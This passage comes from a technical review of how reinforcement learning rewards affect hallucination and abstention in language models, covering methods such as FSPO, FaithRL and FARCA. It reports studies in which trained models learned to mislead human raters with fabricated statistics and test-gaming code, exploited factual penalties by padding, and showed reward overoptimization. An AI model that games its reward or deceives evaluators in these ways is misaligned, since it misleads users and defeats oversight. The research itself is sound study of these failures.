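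Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't weaken this push, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 whether its reward is 0.5, 0 or −0.9. The thresholds derived above have an effect only when a group also contains a right answer. Once the model abstains in every sample, learning stops and it can't return to answering. To avoid this, KARL first lets the model explore which questions it can answer, and only then adjusts how often it abstains.

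A poor verifier can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with simple rules, Llama abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. Such rules often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If they reject 60% of correct answers, a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time is marked correct only 36% of the time, and abstaining seems the better choice. KnowRL's reward was also fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, models trained with it refused either almost never or almost always, depending on the training settings.

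Rewards may still control abstention better than imitation does. R-Tuning, one of TruthRL's baselines, fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know" to every training question it had not answered correctly in 256 attempts. The R-Tuning model then abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. TruthRL's model abstained on 2.7% of them and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

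### Questions with no fixed answer

All these thresholds depend on grading each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. A biography with 15 claims, each 90% likely to be true, has about a 21% chance of containing no error. If one false claim makes the whole reply wrong, the model should refuse under TruthRL's threshold, although a reader would probably want the biography. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each claim, as Luo and colleagues did with reasoning steps.

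People can also express doubt without refusing to answer, by saying "sometime in autumn", leaving out the date or asking what the other person meant. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are incomplete and that some errors depend on context a grader can't see. In their example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The share of right answers among several samples doesn't help here, because the samples may all make the same wrong assumption.

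### Leaderboards that count only right answers

Developers compete on public benchmarks, so even a reliable method may not appeal to them if it lowers their scores. When given documents, Llama answered 52.2% of questions correctly after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 44.4% after TruthRL. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the first model higher, although it gives more than twice as many false answers. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones reverses the ranking, with the first model at 4.5 and the TruthRL model at 25.6.

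Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They have shown that guessing is the best strategy on such benchmarks, and TruthRL's comparison shows that models trained with the same incentive stop abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets added to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. They did not measure how much leaderboards influence the rewards that companies use in training.

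## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning increase hallucination?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them largely with outcome rewards on mathematics and code. A program compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. These rewards are easy to compute and usually reliable, but they don't measure whether the statements in the working are correct, and they cover few of the factual questions people ask.

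### How a correct answer can reinforce a false statement

Suppose a model has to say which is older, the Eiffel Tower or the Empire State Building, and reasons as follows:

1. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899.
2. The Empire State Building opened in 1931.
3. The Eiffel Tower is therefore older.

The final answer is right, so the response earns a reward of 1 even though it gives the wrong year for the tower's opening, which was 1889. If half the answers in the group are right, GRPO gives every word of this response an advantage of +1, including the wrong year. The correct year would have earned the same reward, so training doesn't favor it, which only matters once someone asks when the tower opened.

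Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, looked for such cases in small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. On news articles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave answers that agreed with the article 67% of the time, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer, but even counting only the steps that mattered most to it, just 39% of the chains were entirely faithful.

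They then took correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false steps. The model answered 59% of these unfaithfully. This rate is close to a worst case, because they kept the most damaging of five candidate questions each time. When they trained the model with GRPO on correct answers alone, its answers became more faithful to the text, but its reasoning became less faithful.

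### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Xilun Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using the same six sets of open-ended questions as in their training experiments. Average factual precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen (27.3 against 21.9), but its unsupported claims roughly doubled, from about 20 to 43. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3. GPT-4o still judged the reasoning models' answers better 68% of the time for QwQ and 55% for R1.

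Other comparisons from 2025 also found increased hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI found more severe hallucination in o3 than in o1, an earlier reasoning model. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that, on tests of visual perception, all eight image-processing reasoning models it examined hallucinated more than the models they came from.

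But different tests of the same two DeepSeek models give opposite results. In the table below, the long-answer figures come from Xilun Chen and colleagues, the TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA figures from *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), and the last two rows from Yao and colleagues.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers: claims with support | 55.0% | 44.7% |
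| TruthfulQA: truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA: finds the true answer of two | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA: correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |

Reasoning may help a model recall a fact and combine it with others, which would explain R1's lead on the short questions. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of false answers, because both can rise together. This happened when Wei and colleagues trained Llama with a right-or-wrong reward and tested it without documents.

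Some of the more dramatic results probably reflect technical failures. In Li and Ng's tests, a distilled model with seven billion parameters chose the true answer from two options only 11.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of its replies were probably unfinished or in the wrong format, and so were counted as errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes a related problem in GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning often exceeded the token limit at the medium and high settings.

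### Separating the training from everything else

DeepSeek-R1 and V3 differ in more than reinforcement learning. Before that stage, R1 also learned from written examples of long reasoning, and V3 had its own training as a chatbot. The distilled models learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning stage. Yao and colleagues tested five of the distilled models, and all had lower average accuracy than the models they started from, by 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Imitating long reasoning can therefore lower accuracy even without reinforcement learning.

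Three models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning provide a cleaner comparison, and all three became less accurate on TriviaQA. MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5%, Qwen2.5-7B from 54.5% to 34.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B from 64.1% to 58.5%. Yao and colleagues suspect that training was unstable, since these models often repeated the same flawed argument or gave answers that didn't follow from their reasoning. Four models that learned from examples before reinforcement learning gained 0.6 to 4.7 points across the two tests, which Yao and colleagues credit to the combination of the two stages. But these four were finished models that large developers had trained on their own data, which could also explain the gains.

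In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the training data. They trained two small models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and valid format. One version trained on about 8,500 mathematics problems, and the other also trained on 2,000 factual questions. The table gives the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and on HalluQA, a similar set of questions in Chinese.

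| Model and test | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 30.4% | 18.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HalluQA | 16.4% | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 22.9% | 14.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HalluQA | 7.7% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

This is the best evidence on the question because the algorithm and the kind of reward stayed the same while the training questions changed. Training on mathematics alone made both models less truthful, but adding factual questions made them more truthful than before training. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO to train three models on a mixture of mathematics and factual questions. All three models improved on all three hallucination tests.

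Training on factual questions doesn't always prevent the damage, though. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on such questions with GRPO, its accuracy barely changed, but the share of its answers faithful to the supplied text fell from 90.1% to 81.8%.

Turning reasoning on and off in a single model separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered 65.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly with reasoning and 61.1% without it. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a reference model of an artificial world, found almost no effect in newer systems. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the high setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, mainly because of questions about cause and effect. *PhantomBench*, which asks about things that don't exist, reports more hallucination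 in reasoning models than in others, but no increase with a larger reasoning budget. The amount of reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of hallucination in reasoning models.

### The hallucination tax

Training on ordinary mathematics problems also makes models less likely to decline unanswerable ones, because every training problem has an answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards, the models almost never declined a problem that lacked the information needed to solve it. Instead, they made an unsupported assumption and calculated an answer from it.

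To correct this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the problems unanswerable. In one example, the task is to calculate how many words long a speech should be, given the speaker's pace of 150 words per minute and the number of minutes she has. The altered version omits the number of minutes. They then retrained the models with 10% of the problems altered this way. The models earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering a normal problem or for responding "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 for anything else.

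If a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and the model would otherwise solve it with probability p, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$q > (1-q)\,p.$$

In ordinary training q is zero, so refusing never increases the expected reward. If 10% of problems are altered and the model can't recognise them, refusing increases it only if p is below 1/9. A model that learns to spot missing information can do much better, because q is close to 1 for the altered problems and close to 0 for the rest.

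The table shows how often the models refused altered mathematics problems and unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Mathematics: ordinary training | Mathematics: 10% altered | Factual: ordinary training | Factual: 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
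| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The remedy worked in the three larger models and carried over from mathematics to factual questions. It lowered scores by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems, and by at most 5 points on the other four mathematics tests. Some of this drop may come from faulty training data, since about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems failed a manual check. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began to refuse ordinary factual questions.

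### Li and Ng's theory

Li and Ng argue that outcome rewards cause hallucination through the way training proceeds. They consider a model that answers a question correctly with probability p and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, a wrong answer then produces no update, and a right one produces an update g. The average update is pg, and its variance is

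$$p(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Li and Ng call the variance of the update extremely high when p, the chance of a right answer, is small. The variance itself shrinks with p, but its ratio to the square of the average update is (1−p)/p, which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. On hard questions, the model therefore learns nothing most of the time and then makes a sudden jump. GRPO has the same problem. With eight answers per group, as in Li and Ng's experiments, and p at 1%, 92% of groups contain no right answer.

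They next argue that finding a rare right answer requires high entropy, or variety in the model's output, because the model has to keep trying unlikely outputs. This also makes false statements more likely. The argument describes what a successful search would need, but doesn't prove that real training keeps entropy that high.

Finally, a model can become stuck on a wrong answer. If it gives that answer every time, every sample earns 0, so the gradient is zero and the model stops learning. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although they acknowledge it is strictly a minimum, since even a small chance of a right answer would raise the expected reward.

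The arguments about variance and stuck answers explain why errors survive training, but not why they would become more common. All three arguments also apply to outcome rewards on factual questions, yet those rewards made models more truthful in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The theory may describe real obstacles, but it can't explain why the training data matter so much.

Li and Ng provide more direct evidence from a manual check of 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. In the next most common type of error, R1 reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong answer.

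### FSPO: a reward for each sentence

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks every sentence of the reasoning. For factual questions that come with Wikipedia passages, an entailment classifier gives each of the N sentences a score s of +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole output is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j.$$

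In the Eiffel Tower example, the passages contradict the first sentence and support the other two, so the reward is 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. If the year were correct, the reward would be 2.

FSPO then computes the GRPO advantage and changes its sign wherever it conflicts with a sentence's score. The table shows the result for outputs with an advantage of +0.8 or −0.8.

| Sentence | Output's advantage +0.8 | Output's advantage −0.8 |
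|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neither | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Training therefore makes "1899" less likely even though the final answer was right. It also reinforces a true sentence when the final answer is wrong.

Li and Ng used 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems for training. Scores on the hallucination tests below are the share of truthful answers or correct choices. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

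| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Ordinary GRPO on the same data would probably have produced part of these gains. In Li and Ng's own comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, FSPO did better than GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. Later groups that used FSPO as a baseline got mixed results. Xie and colleagues found it worse than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on hallucination tests, while Hu and colleagues found it better in six of nine. Both groups were promoting their own methods and may not have tuned FSPO well, but its advantage over GRPO remains uncertain.

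### Assigning credit more precisely

A model can exploit scores for single sentences by writing true sentences that contribute nothing to the answer, much as it can exploit rewards for supported claims. Nie and colleagues encountered this while developing FaithRL, published in February 2026. FaithRL rewards faithful sentences only when the final answer is right, and gives every word of the reasoning −1 when the answer is wrong. A sentence that nearly repeats an earlier one loses 0.2, and the penalty grows with each further repetition.

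FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model generate a new continuation from that point. If the original output earns −1 and the new one earns +1, the two rewards cancel for the shared opening. Training then suppresses the original continuation and reinforces the new one without penalising the good steps before the error.

The table shows scores for answering questions about supplied texts, averaged over five test sets. Faithfulness is the share of answers that a judge model classified as consistent with the text, and accuracy is an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer.

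| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithfulness | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithfulness | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

On news questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of unfaithful sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Without resampling, average faithfulness was 67.2%, about the same as before training.

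In July 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed SSC-GRPO, a method that needs no evidence passages. They sampled 2,500 problems and found that in nearly 70% of Qwen3-4B's faulty solutions, the model had made a factual error that it avoided when asked about the fact separately. Other attempts at the problem might therefore contain the correct fact. SSC-GRPO has the model compare each step of a solution with its other sampled solutions, and gives those with correct answers four times as much weight as the rest. In a successful solution, steps that agree with the others get more credit. The adjustment is at most 20% and never changes the sign of the advantage.

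Across four mathematics tests and three hallucination tests, SSC-GRPO outscored the best competing method by an average of 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. More than half of the 1.8 points came from solving two more problems in a 30-question mathematics competition. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SSC-GRPO scored 55.3% on TruthfulQA and 71.1% on HaluEval-QA, compared with 54.5% and 69.8% for plain GRPO. The share of problems with the kind of factual error that Hu and colleagues targeted fell from 22.8% before training to 16.9% after. The method takes about 40% more time than GRPO, and it can't correct a misconception that appears in every sample.

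FARCA, which Xie and colleagues presented in August 2026, assigns credit to individual words. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into atomic claims and identifies the words that express each one, so a true name and a false date in one sentence receive different signals. A verifier gives each claim a score r from −1 to +1. FARCA then removes the most relevant evidence sentence and checks the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the verifier probably wasn't relying on the evidence, and its verdict counts for less. With Δ for the size of the change, the weight w and the adjusted advantage are

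$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-0.16}{0.2}\right),\qquad \bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|.$$

Suppose the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 scores −0.8, in an output with an advantage of +1. If removing the evidence changes the score by 0.6, w is 0.90 and the claim's words get an advantage of −0.62, so training makes them less likely. If removing the evidence doesn't change the score, w is 0.31 and the words get an advantage of +0.44, so training makes them more likely.

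On Qwen2.5-3B, FARCA scored 45.4% on TruthfulQA and 25.8% on HalluQA, compared with 42.6% and 22.7% for plain GRPO trained on the same data. FARCA averaged 25.4 over four hallucination tests, compared with 24.4 both when signals went to whole sentences and when all verdicts counted equally. Plain GRPO averaged 23.2 when trained on the full data and 9.7 when trained on mathematics alone. In this experiment, adding 2,000 factual questions therefore improved the average by about 13.5 points, while assigning credit more precisely added about 2.

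## Why do these rewards favour what sounds right over what is right?

Even a method that assigns credit to single words needs a checker to determine which claims to reward. Training makes claims that pass the check more likely, so a false claim that passes can become more common, as the wrong dissertation title did in the first example.

### The errors that remain

Suppose half of a model's claims are true. Another 40% are false but easy to check, such as a wrong capital city, and the remaining 10% are false and hard to check, such as a wrong year for a minor event. The checker accepts 95% of the true claims, 5% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. If training multiplies the probability p of each kind of claim by its acceptance rate a, the new probabilities are

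$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}.$$

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, with log a as the reward and β = 1.

| Kind of claim | Before training | Checker accepts | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 95% | 81.2% |
| False, easy to check | 40% | 5% | 3.4% |
| False, hard to check | 10% | 90% | 15.4% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 81%, but hard-to-check errors grow from a fifth of all errors to about four-fifths, and they also make up a larger share of everything the model writes.

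The checker's results also overstate the gain. It rejected 41.5% of the original claims and 8.8% of the new ones, a drop of almost four-fifths. The share of claims that were actually false fell by less than two-thirds, from 50% to 19%.

Running the checker on the original claims and deleting those it rejected would have reached the same 81% without any training. Training helps much less if a reader already does this, because among the claims that pass the check, the false share falls only from 19% to 15%.

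An image discriminator that accepts any realistic tumour also rewards plausibility over accuracy. People do the same if they judge an answer without the time or evidence to check it.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written. Labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, it used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

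OpenAI published results for all three stages. The first column below shows the share of outputs containing made-up information on tasks, such as summarisation, where the answer should come from the supplied text. Higher TruthfulQA scores are better.

| Model | Made-up information | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Demonstrations only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

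*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. All of that improvement came from training on demonstrations, and the preference stage then more than doubled the rate. On TruthfulQA, however, the whole gain came from the preference stage. Training on preferences evidently reduced one kind of falsehood and increased another.

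Labellers still preferred the answers of the preference-trained model to those of the model trained only on demonstrations. One possible reason is that OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness first while they were producing the training data, and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. A labeller following the first instruction could reasonably rank a full answer with one invented detail above an accurate but less complete one. The reward model also predicted labellers' preferences imperfectly, identifying the preferred answer about 70% of the time when tested on people whose rankings it had not learned from.

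These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is not unique to them. In the FLAME paper, Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that the usual practice of training on demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning often makes models state more false facts.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

InstructGPT's figures don't show whether people had become worse at noticing its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare each rater's verdict with the truth.

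In the first task, Llama-2-7B was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The model learned the format from examples and was then trained with PPO against one of two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

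In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each. A pilot study had found that raters judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different raters' verdicts.

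Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluation used 250 questions per task. Raters saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

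| Task and reward | Approval by raters | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were barely more likely to be correct, but raters approved more of them. With the task-specific reward, raters who could see the passage did worse than chance.

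The invented example above has the same pattern. Its checker accepts 22% of false claims before training and 75% afterwards. The checker hasn't changed, but a larger share of the false claims are now ones it can't catch.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A few gullible raters didn't cause the result, since 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, depending on the task and reward. Raters didn't try less hard on those outputs either. They used the full three minutes for arguments from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

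Training changed the model's arguments. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model stayed consistent and invented more convincing evidence. In one answer about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong choice with fabricated economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

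The trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on running their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One trained program passed every test its rater tried but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true outcome, rewarding only correct choices and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, while raters' approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. For the questions, however, the control reward ignored the argument, so training did not encourage the model to write a persuasive one, and raters often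 marked its answers as "unsure". The control therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model were rewarded for being both correct and convincing.

Three minutes isn't enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and raters with more time would probably have caught more errors. The models were also small by current standards. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback used in practice comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each comparison. They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had been almost perfect at exposing a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model trained with PPO.

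A later analysis, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to the truth, and that the effects go beyond sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The other effects it lists are empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A program that checks atomic claims would penalise only the unverified claims. It would find nothing to check in empty rhetoric, it could easily find evidence for weasel words such as "some experts suggest", and it can pass every sentence of a paltering answer.

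### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker can consult documents for every claim. But if the checker is a language model judging from memory, it may have learned the same misconceptions as the model it scores. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers repeat a common myth and one is correct. A judge that has learned the same myth gives the seven a reward of 1 each and the correct answer 0. Under GRPO, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the correct answer gets −2.65, so training strongly suppresses the correct answer.

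Some training set-ups leave room for rewarding answers that only sound right. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 prompts. Half of these came from ordinary chatbot conversations and had no source document, so the judge could fall back on its own knowledge. A source document doesn't fully prevent the problem, since the entailment classifier that Roit and colleagues used accepted added details that weren't in the article.

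Searching for evidence helps with shared misconceptions, but the evidence may be missing. When it is, a checker that penalises only contradictions accepts false details, and one that requires support rejects true ones. Requiring support also rewards a model for switching to well-documented subjects.

The checker can go wrong even when good evidence exists. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical chatbot and the checker that helped train it. A small model extracts the claims from each answer, and a search agent compares them with clinical guidelines and similar sources. The small model found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted from the same answers, and the chatbot receives no penalty for a false claim that the small model misses.

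To save time, the system also stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meaning, which eliminates about 85% of the searches. Baichuan's researchers warn that the system may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in a drug's dosage. A claim with a false dose could then be given the verdict for a correct one.

Finally, a checker can judge every claim correctly and still reward a poor answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues' model raised its score with true statements that had little to do with the question. In a medical answer, such padding can also hide a dangerous error. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten harmless true ones halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, but the patient still receives both false claims.

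### When more training makes answers worse

In the first example, the checker accepted 95% of true claims and 90% of hard-to-check errors, so stronger training on the same reward would still favour true claims. Now suppose it accepts 97% of these errors, perhaps because an invented date sounds more authoritative than an accurate "around 1850". The table shows the best policy as the KL penalty weakens, again with log a as the reward.

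| β | Claims the checker accepts | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 80.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 82.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 80.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.7% | 63.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 38.4% |

At first, the checker's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy both rise because training removes the easy errors. Once those are gone, the only way to increase acceptance further is to replace truths with more convincing falsehoods. Acceptance keeps rising slowly while accuracy eventually falls below its starting point, so someone watching only the checker's score would miss the decline.

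Researchers call this *reward overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it by using one large reward model in place of human judgement and training policies against smaller reward models trained on its labels. During training, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives overoptimization as the reason for InstructGPT's KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, but it doesn't show when further training will start to make the outputs worse.

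Two experiments from 2026 show part of this behaviour in training for factual or informative answers. When Baichuan's researchers rewarded only the quality of medical advice, judged against a checklist, the model's score on a medical benchmark rose to about 0.68, but its hallucination rate also rose, to about 8%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the coverage of important points, coverage rose sharply within about a hundred training steps, and the share of fully supported answers collapsed. Both rewards left out factual support, so these runs show that a model can get worse at something its reward omits. A closer test of overoptimization would be to train a model on a factual reward at increasing strengths and have people check its claims each time.

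### Weighting and gating the penalty

The usual way to add factual accuracy to a reward for good advice is to subtract the share of false claims. Baichuan's researchers found that models could exploit this penalty by diluting errors with trivial truths or by writing short, overcautious answers. They made two changes to the penalty, one to address each problem.

Against dilution, they group claims with nearly the same meaning and count each group once, so that repeating a truth in different words no longer helps. Each group k also has a weight w, which is the greatest similarity between its representative claim and any sentence in the answer. The factual term is

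$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\,\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{claim } k \text{ is refuted or uncertain}]}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The researchers intend the weights to make errors in the central diagnosis count for more than errors in marginal remarks, but it isn't clear that the weights do this. A filler sentence that states one simple fact is very similar to the claim extracted from it, so the claim should also get a high weight. Grouping prevents a model from diluting the penalty by repeating itself, but the model could still lower the penalty by padding its answer with ten different true statements.

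Against overcautious answers, a gate λ switches the penalty on only when the advice is already good:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right).$$

The task score R_task runs from 0 to 1. The gate is almost closed when R_task is 0.75 and almost fully open when it is 0.95. The table shows the total reward for answers with different weighted shares of unsupported claims.

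| Task score | Gate | Reward with 5% unsupported | Reward with 20% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A weak answer loses nothing for its errors, so the model can learn to give full advice before errors reduce its reward. However, when an answer has many errors, the gate can give the model an incentive to offer slightly worse advice. In the last column, an answer with a task score of 0.90 earns less than one with a score of 0.80 and the same share of errors. Under the formula, this can happen only if more than 8% of the weighted claims lack support. The model's average was about 8% before this training and between 4% and 5% afterwards, so the incentive probably affected only the answers with the most unsupported claims.

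The method worked well by Baichuan's own measurements. The comparison below uses HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factual reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Refuted claims fell by almost half, while the quality of advice dropped by about one point. In a separate experiment, the ordinary penalty reduced hallucination about as much as the new one but greatly lowered the benchmark score, which supports combining the changes. Baichuan's researchers didn't report the effects of the weights and the gate separately.

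They measured hallucination rates with an improved version of the training verifier, which used GPT-5 to extract claims and ran a new search for each one instead of reusing old verdicts. This should expose errors that the training verifier missed because of its small extractor or stored verdicts. It would not expose errors that the search agent misjudges in both versions.

The researchers also probed the model's knowledge separately and compared its false claims with what it appeared to have learned. After training, 44.9% of the refuted claims agreed with that knowledge, a larger share than before. They call these "honest errors" and conclude that the reward mainly made the model stick to what it had learned, without adding new knowledge. A judge with the same misconceptions would accept such errors, so catching them depends largely on the search.

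Baichuan also updates its checklist for good advice during training. A program searches for answers that score highly despite hidden defects and drafts new checklist items to catch them, which human experts review before use. This resembles OpenAI's prover-verifier game, which trained the verifier on wrong solutions written to fool it. The updates can correct a weakness only if the program or the experts detect it.

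### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

Weighting and gating control the penalty for what a model says, but a factual penalty gives no credit for an important point. Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, rewarded such points directly with a *rubric*, a checklist written for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted one, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merged the drafts. Some points are required and others optional. If an answer covers r of the R required points and o of the O optional ones, its coverage is

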